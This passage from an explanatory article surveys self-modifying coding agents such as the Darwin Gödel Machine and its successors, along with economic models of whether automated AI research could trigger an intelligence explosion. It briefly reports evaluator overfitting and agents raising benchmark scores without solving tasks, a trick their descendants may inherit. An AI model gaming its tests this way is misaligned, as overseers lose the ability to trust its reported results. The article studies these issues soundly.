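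On a budget of \$20 per problem, the batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, and independent sampling did so on four. The batch method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts don't mean much. The simple methods failed badly on one problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. They found an arrangement of 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve found one of 593.

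The way people set up a problem seems to matter more than the search method. In one of the nine problems, where the goal is to lower a certain bound, AlphaEvolve lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt mattered too. With expert advice on packing circles, ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in three runs out of three, but with minimal advice it did so in only one.

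A good setup can take a lot of human work. Google DeepMind reports that it prepared most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. By Socher's standard, a system that relies on people for this work hasn't automated the research.

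Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems of this kind on 16 tasks and had a language model classify every edit. The most common edit by far was a change to a numerical setting. Changes to the program's structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems spent less of their effort on them. About 30 percent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

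Some runs also overfitted the evaluator. In the programming contests among the 16 tasks, the search uses scores from public tests, but hidden tests determine the final result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the contest problems examined. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

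AlphaEvolve improves the programs that people give it but does not change its own search code. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the search to the agent itself. Like the original Gödel machine, it can rewrite its own code, but it does not have to prove first that each rewrite is useful. It makes a change, tests it and keeps the result. The paper's five authors all now work at Recursive, according to GV.

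The process starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that lets the model act. The scaffold has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. This agent is the first member of an archive, and each iteration adds at most one new agent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero. Under a simplified rule that divides the score by one plus the number of children, an agent that scores 50 percent and has four children gets a weight of 10. An agent that scores 30 percent and has no children gets a weight of 30, which makes it three times as likely to be chosen.

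**Self-modification.** The parent examines the logs of its benchmark attempts and proposes a feature that might have helped. It then receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in a copy of its code, which becomes the child.

Each child agent first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. The system discards it if it can't. Otherwise the child joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, a child that solves more than 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.

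Because the archive keeps weak agents, the search can later build better ones from them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that built only on its top scorer would not have built on either.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of access to the language model as significant. The table also includes results on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, and results from tests of whether the improvements transferred.

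| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

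The transfer results are good evidence that the search found something more general than tricks for one model or one benchmark. The evolved scaffold tripled the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had done no better than its predecessor with the starting scaffold. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was much weaker, with a gain of only 4.5 percentage points.

The improvements were fairly ordinary. The evolved agent could view part of a file instead of all of it and replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one, which raises the score partly by using more computation per task.

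Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The best agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the smaller set was probably not much easier. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar effect when they used automated search to design scaffolds for mathematics problems. The chosen scaffolds did worse when tested again, and all of them scored lower than a simple majority vote among several answers.

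Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. In the first, only the starting agent made modifications, and scores rose early and then levelled off. The plateau is the paper's most direct evidence for recursion in the strict sense, since it suggests that the improved agents in the full system were also better at making improvements. The second ablation removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

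The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its underlying language model, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or the benchmarks. Because the model was fixed, all the gains came from using it better. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at modifying its own code. That is plausible for coding agents, because modifying their own code is a coding task, but it needn't hold for other kinds of agent.

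An agent can also raise its score on a fixed benchmark without solving the task. Some agents have done this, and their descendants may inherit the trick.

### Scoring a lineage by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine judges a potential parent mainly by its own score. This is a poor guide if the aim is to find agents that will have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose authors include Schmidhuber, instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the estimate as:

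$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C}$$

CMP stands for "clade metaproductivity". $S_a^C$ is the total number of tasks that the members of agent $a$'s clade have solved, and $F_a^C$ is the total number they have failed.

If agent A solves 5 out of 10 tasks and its two children solve 4 and 3 out of 10, its clade (the agent and its descendants) has solved 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. If agent B solves only 4 but its children solve 6 and 7, its clade has solved 17 out of 30, or 57 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore tend to modify B next, even though A itself scores higher. An agent with no children has only its own results as evidence, so the method allows for uncertainty and gives agents with little evidence a chance of being modified.

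When the search ends, it picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, not the highest raw score, so luck affects the choice less. If the estimate is the 5th percentile of what the evidence supports, an agent that solved all 5 of its tasks gets about 0.61, while one that solved 45 out of 50 gets about 0.80.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, including a fixed standard of success, a system that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could do what the original Gödel machine does. Real systems only have estimates from a limited number of tests. Still, Iacob and colleagues describe the method as more sample-efficient than the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, meaning it needs fewer tests to find good agents.

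### Making the improvement procedure editable

Getting better at reviewing scientific papers doesn't make an agent better at editing code, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's approach doesn't carry over to paper review. HyperAgents, a 2026 system by Jenny Zhang, Clune and others, addresses this by including two agents in each candidate. The task agent does the work, and the meta-agent modifies the task agent's code and its own. The search can therefore also improve the procedure that makes the improvements.

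The system extended self-modification to tasks such as reviewing papers, grading proofs and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train robots. For the robot task, the search scores reward functions by how well a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, and a later test uses jumping instead. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) say that HyperAgents brought gains in several domains. They built a similar pair of agents to design optimisation algorithms, and report that its best designs beat recent human-designed ones.

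In Yu and colleagues' system, the agents can rewrite their own instructions, but the researchers fixed both the rule for choosing which earlier design to modify and the scoring formula. A standard the agents didn't set therefore still determines which changes to the improvement procedure are kept.

### Letting the evaluators evolve

The Red Queen Gödel Machine allows part of that standard to change. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system evolves task agents, which write code, papers or proofs, together with the evaluator agents that judge their work.

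Scores from different moments wouldn't be comparable if the evaluators changed all the time, so the system divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the task agents while challengers develop alongside it. At the end, the system compares all the evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. If a challenger does best, it replaces the frozen evaluator, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

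Iacob and colleagues compared this system with HGM-H, which combines HyperAgents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and keeps its evaluators fixed. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The Red Queen agent solved 82.1 percent of the tasks held back for the final test, and the HGM-H agent 75.0 percent. These percentages could come from a test set of as few as 28 tasks, in which case the agents' scores would differ by only two tasks.

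In the same experiment, the evolved scaffold helped a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, much more at low effort than at high effort. With a minimal scaffold, the model solved 68.8 percent at low effort and 83.0 percent at high effort. The evolved scaffold added 13.3 percentage points at low effort, slightly less than the gain from switching to high effort. At high effort, it added only 2.7 points, bringing the score to 85.7 percent. Much of what the search found seems to replace reasoning that the model could have done anyway at higher effort.

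Evolving the evaluators is most useful for tasks that have no direct test, such as writing a scientific paper. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5 percent of the papers by the best Red Queen writer, against 21.8 percent for the HGM-H writer. The strictest reviewer accepted 5 percent of the Red Queen writer's papers. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, and no human reviewed the papers.

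The experiments also showed that the HGM-H reviewer was biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system reduced this bias by collecting AI-written papers that its earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80 percent of the time.

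Results were less impressive in proof writing. The best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for Olympiad mathematics. This difference was well within the margin of error, and the two systems scored almost the same when Iacob and colleagues left their own grader out of the panel. The human-designed system also wrote more proofs that earned full marks.

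The Red Queen system still has fixed parts. Its language model doesn't change during the search, and neither does the code that runs the search and records the scores. The known answers used to compare evaluators also stay the same, and for papers and proofs they come from people. Fixed answers keep the evaluators from drifting towards whatever the task agents produce, but they also mean that evaluators of papers and proofs are still measured against human judgement.

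### What the 2026 surveys conclude

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide self-improving agents by what they change. One group updates the language model itself, using data or feedback the system has generated or collected. The other changes the scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. They find that changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo, while changes to the model last longer and help with a wider range of tasks. They see growing evidence of substantial gains from self-improvement in agents built on language models.

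Ren and colleagues also cite EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, as a reason for caution. EURISKO could already modify its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The researchers think today's agents have the same basic need for a reliable way to evaluate their own changes.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, made a point similar to Schlak's. He said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. If a system can't tell whether a change is good, its self-improvement may stop after the first round. Clune thinks solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refinement. He compares self-improving AI today with image generation a decade ago, just before it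 improved dramatically.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's first ablation fits Wen and colleagues' conclusion that systems have become better at improving themselves only in limited settings. The agents got better at modifying a scaffold, but the model inside it stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training scripts and produce new models, a step they left out because it would take too much computation.

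## The case that automated AI research leads to an intelligence explosion

AI companies produce new models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do. Much of that work is programming and running experiments, which AI systems increasingly do. The current case for an intelligence explosion assumes that AI will eventually do all of it. A large workforce of AI researchers, each about as good as a human expert, might be enough to start the explosion, whereas Good's argument relied on a single machine that surpasses every person at everything.

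### Reinvesting intelligence in research

In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky put the question in roughly the form that economists now use. He asked about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking an AI system gets back when it uses its thinking to make AI better. Ability grows faster and faster if each gain leads to a larger one, and levels off if each leads to a smaller one.

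Some of Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came from human evolution. The 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees are only about 1 percent of the time since the first neurons appeared. If each further step in intelligence had needed far more selection than the one before, the last steps should have taken the longest, and they didn't. This evidence is suggestive at best, because selection for intelligence may have been unusually strong in our ancestors, in which case more of it took place in those 6 million years than their length suggests. Yudkowsky treated much of the matter as open and proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believed in, so that historical data could rule some of them out.

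Twelve years later, Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, attempted something close to this for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company.
2. The company can run far more of these automated researchers than it has human ones, so its software improves much faster.
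3. Better software gives the company more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips.
4. Meanwhile, each further improvement is harder to find, because researchers use up the easy ones first.
5. If the growth of the workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even if the company never gets another chip.

"Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and scaffolds. Eth and Davidson focus on software because better chips require years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software almost immediately. They expect the supply of chips to grow too, which would make an explosion more likely.

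The size of the workforce in step 2 can be estimated from computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI agents on research tasks, the agents produced about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and it leaves no computing power for customers. The 20 million researchers also could not all work usefully at once, since many would duplicate one another's efforts.

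The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years, and that full automation in that time is a serious possibility. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is a sign that more people now accept their argument, but it is not a fully independent check on it.

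Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, defends step 1 by analogy with mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel points out that AI systems went from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 to hundreds of research results in 2026. They did this mostly through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, with little sign that they could pose deep new questions. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same kind of work, because an AI company wants a training recipe that works and has little interest in theory for its own sake. The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a recipe that works in a small training run may fail in a large one, and testing it at that scale is expensive.

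### A model of the feedback loop

The argument turns on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Chan and colleagues compare the two with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much work of a given quality a company gets from a fixed set of chips. When $S$ doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Let $E$ be research effort, which for now is the number of human researchers. The growth rate of software is then:

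$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they get in one another's way. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. If it is 1, a team of constant size improves software half as fast each time $S$ doubles. If the first doubling took one year, the next would take two years and the one after that four.

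A company with human researchers can therefore keep up a steady pace only by hiring. The growth rate stays constant if $E^{\lambda}$ grows as fast as $S^{\beta}$, which means that software doubles $\lambda/\beta$ times for each doubling of effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

In a field that grows steadily, $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

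Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of automated researchers that fit on the company's chips is proportional to $S$, so $E = kS$ for some constant $k$. Putting this into the first equation gives:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{(kS)^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}} = k^{\lambda} S^{\lambda - \beta}$$

If $r$ is above 1, then $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so the exponent on the right is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If $r$ is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is steady. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down, because although a doubling of software still doubles the workforce, the larger workforce can't make up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

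Each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda - \beta}$. Take $\beta = 1$, so that $r = \lambda$. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes $2^{-0.2}$, or about 87 percent, of the time of the one before. With $r = 0.8$, each takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the first ten, which together improve software about a thousandfold, go like this:

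| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. That total is $1/(1 - 0.87)$, or about 7.7, times the length of the first doubling, which here comes to a little under four years.

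The bottom row shows that a big enough jump at the start can matter more than whether growth speeds up or slows down afterwards. If the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers made the first doubling ten times faster, it would take 18 days. Even with $r$ at 0.8, all ten doublings would then take about a year, much less than in the top row.

The equation doesn't represent the automated researchers becoming smarter. If $S$ measures running efficiency, an improvement lets the company run more copies of the same system. If it measures training efficiency, an improvement lets the company train a more capable system, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that each gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could overstate the value of greater capability, or understate it, since even a very large number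 of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the workforce behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson gathered evidence on software progress. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, although cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for language-model software as a whole. They concluded that this probably outpaced the growth in research effort, which they approximated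 by the number of researchers, so $r$ is probably above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on. They measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in a field, and found central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90 percent intervals are wide:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

The estimates favour acceleration but don't establish it, because two of the three include values well below 1, at which progress would slow down after full automation.

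Some possible errors are larger than these intervals suggest. Counting authors gives the wrong answer if the field's boundary is drawn in the wrong place. For example, if the number of language-model researchers doubled while software doubled twice, $r$ would appear to be 2. But if much of the progress came from people in neighbouring fields whose numbers had quadrupled, the true value would be closer to 1.

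A more serious problem is that AI companies were acquiring chips rapidly throughout the period. Some of the best-known improvements, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. An estimate that credits researchers with progress that also depended on extra chips will be too high for a future with a fixed number of chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count computing power as well as people in research effort. As a rough calibration, they assume that the number of researchers, the computing power for experiments and the efficiency of algorithms all tripled every year, which puts the returns to research at 1, exactly on the boundary.

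Other omissions push the estimates down. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, including better scaffolds. Chan and colleagues don't know how these errors balance out. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring AI companies to report to governments and third-party auditors how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, since better estimates of $r$ depend on those figures. The literature is also very small. Whitfill, for example, co-wrote both the estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and the paper that puts the returns at 1.

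### How fast and how large an explosion might be

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate a possible pace of software improvement. On average across the three subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

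The 17-month estimate depends on $\lambda$ and the starting pace of progress as well as $r$. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same $r$ but a $\lambda$ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The calculation also starts from today's pace, although Chan and colleagues expect full automation to add millions of researchers. The acceleration would take less time if those researchers could contribute immediately.

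The calculation also assumes that only the difficulty of finding new ideas slows research. Chan and colleagues list other obstacles, including limits on computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation and training runs that can take three months or more. People who think an explosion is likely see a possible way around each of them. With more efficient algorithms, some experiments need less computing power. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training run instead of starting again. AI agents doing AI research can also generate their own training data by making a change, testing it and seeing whether it helped. Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence of how much most of these workarounds would help.

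Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures assume that AI has already automated AI research.

The size of the explosion depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which nobody knows. The researchers estimated this by asking various people how much more efficient than the human brain an AI system could become. In a later exchange with a critic, one of them agreed it was fair to call their range much too narrow, and that a wider one would give more weight to very large explosions. The 20 percent figure therefore rests more on judgement than on measurement.

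### Why the time for one pass through the loop matters

With the values that Chan and colleagues use, software improves ten times as fast after 17 months. The same equation then predicts infinitely many further doublings in roughly the next two months, which no one expects to happen. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems take time however many researchers work on them.

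One problem is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, so research speeds up the moment software gets slightly better. In practice, an AI system has to design, train, test and deploy a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows that the generation time, more than the size of each improvement, determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, meaning that the model's measure of ability would pass every finite level before some fixed date.

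Suppose each pass takes six months. After five years, the system has completed ten passes. Each added a finite amount, so the system's ability is still finite, however quickly the additions grew. The same holds for any date and any minimum time per pass. For example, if no pass can take less than a day, five years allow at most 1,826 passes.

An asymptote needs infinitely many passes in a finite time, so the passes must become shorter without limit. They must also do so quickly enough. In Solomonoff's speed explosion they do, because each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. But if the first pass takes six months, the second a half of that time, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total is:

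$$6 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots\right)\ \text{months}$$

This sum grows without limit. The system gets through about 12,000 passes in the first five years, but it never reaches infinity.

Ord states the general result as a theorem. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th pass and $\Delta S_n$ is the improvement it brings, growth reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

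$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta S_n = \infty$$

The condition on the left requires the generation time to shrink fast enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite period. The condition on the right is much easier to meet, since the improvements don't have to grow. They can stay the same size on every pass, or even shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions.

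Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Ord estimates that one feedback loop could take decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for a better scaffold. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of gains soon if nothing else changed. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, every doubling from the third onward takes less than the three months that a large training run can take today. To stay on that path, a company would have to make its training runs much shorter, get several doublings out of each one, or find most of its improvements without retraining.

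Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. Suppose that a system's ability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level, compared with about three times if growth had stayed at 10 percent, yet it is finite at every date. In the simplest continuous models, anything faster than exponential growth leads to an asymptote, but Ord finds that once the loop takes time, one should normally expect faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote.

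He considers one sequence quite plausible. At first, progress is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. This second phase is the explosion, and it ends when the generation time reaches its minimum, possibly long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Growth then becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as the system approaches some limit on its ability.

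Ord doesn't present this as reassuring. Even if automated research only made progress ten times as fast and never accelerated again, society would have to deal with a decade of AI development every year. Chan and colleagues would probably call that an intelligence explosion, since they use the term for any dramatic speed-up that compresses years of progress into months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for ability that goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord's result is strong evidence against an explosion in this narrower sense, but very weak evidence against one in the broader sense.

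### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The equations above describe research that AI does alone. Today people and AI systems do research together, and Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is in this case. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They estimate that current systems fall short of this, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

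In their model, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms more efficient. To find the strength of the whole loop, they multiply the strengths of the three links. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms does the same. They put the returns to research at 1. With these figures, the loop sustains itself if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which requires each point to increase research effort by about 15 percent.

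The available evidence suggests a smaller number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48 percent instead of 100 percent, and the product of the three links would be about 0.56.

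Even 9 percent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster staff don't speed up research as a whole by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 percent.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a newer estimate of ten times. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research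 computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable best guess, but a single better measurement could overturn it.

The evidence that the loop is strengthening doesn't depend on these exact values. A slight improvement to a very weak model doesn't help a researcher, but an improvement to a model that can already run experiments may save days of work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would hide such a change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 percent a point, but the recent rate would be 19 percent, above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. No one has published the measurements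 that would show whether this has happened.

Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may not stay that way, because AI could be good at improving some parts of the training process and not others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost half as much as before, and the acceleration would end there. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think progress could accelerate in tasks with quick, clear tests, such as programming and mathematics, while broader abilities improved much more slowly. AI research might then speed up greatly without producing superintelligence in the usual sense, at least until some discovery carried over to the harder tasks.

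Economic feedback could also strengthen the loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. When Cunningham and colleagues add these channels to the model, the sum of all the channels has to exceed 1. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the economic channels would have to contribute more than 0.44. The researchers haven't yet estimated these channels, and expect them to work more slowly than software improvements.

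## The case that self-improvement will stay gradual

By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the self-improvement loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop is much weaker and would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

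Naam's chart of the loop uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the threshold is 1, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would score between 0.1 and 0.2. If the model's other figures stay the same, AI raised research productivity by 28 to 64 percent over the 16 points of capability gained since early 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. On this reading, much of the disagreement is about how far to believe people's reports that AI makes them faster.

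In a November 2026 essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith summarises Naam's other reasons. One is OpenAI data in which AI automates only short stretches of the research process. Another is that speeding up progress takes exponentially growing amounts of money and computing power. Naam still expects this gradual progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith points out that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians in about three years, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

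Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with inventions such as electricity. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners first tried to use electricity as a direct replacement for their steam engines, which didn't work. It took 40 years to develop factories that sent power wherever it was needed and arranged the machines around an assembly line.

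This is mainly an argument about how soon AI will change the economy, and Narayanan limits it to a future without a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. An AI company can use its own systems before anyone else does, and it can reorganise its research much faster than an economy can reorganise its work. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect self-improvement mostly through funding, because if other firms take decades to benefit fully from AI, they will pay for fewer chips in the meantime.

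Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that AI needs a different design that learns to predict that behavior. If he is right, automated research might perfect language models without overcoming their limits. But automated researchers might also find such a design, since AI research requires little knowledge of the physical world.

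### Steps that stay at human speed

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Nine go into programming and running experiments, and one goes into choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does the nine weeks of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if AI did that work instantly, the remaining week would limit the gain to a factor of ten. If AI can't help with half of the work, the project can never become more than twice as fast.

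In general, if AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist applies similar reasoning to medicine. However many cancer drugs AI invents, each still needs years of clinical trials and regulatory approval.

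Adding more AI workers doesn't remove such a bottleneck. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects blog, argues that putting more agents on a problem produces more repetition and waste. Its author expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

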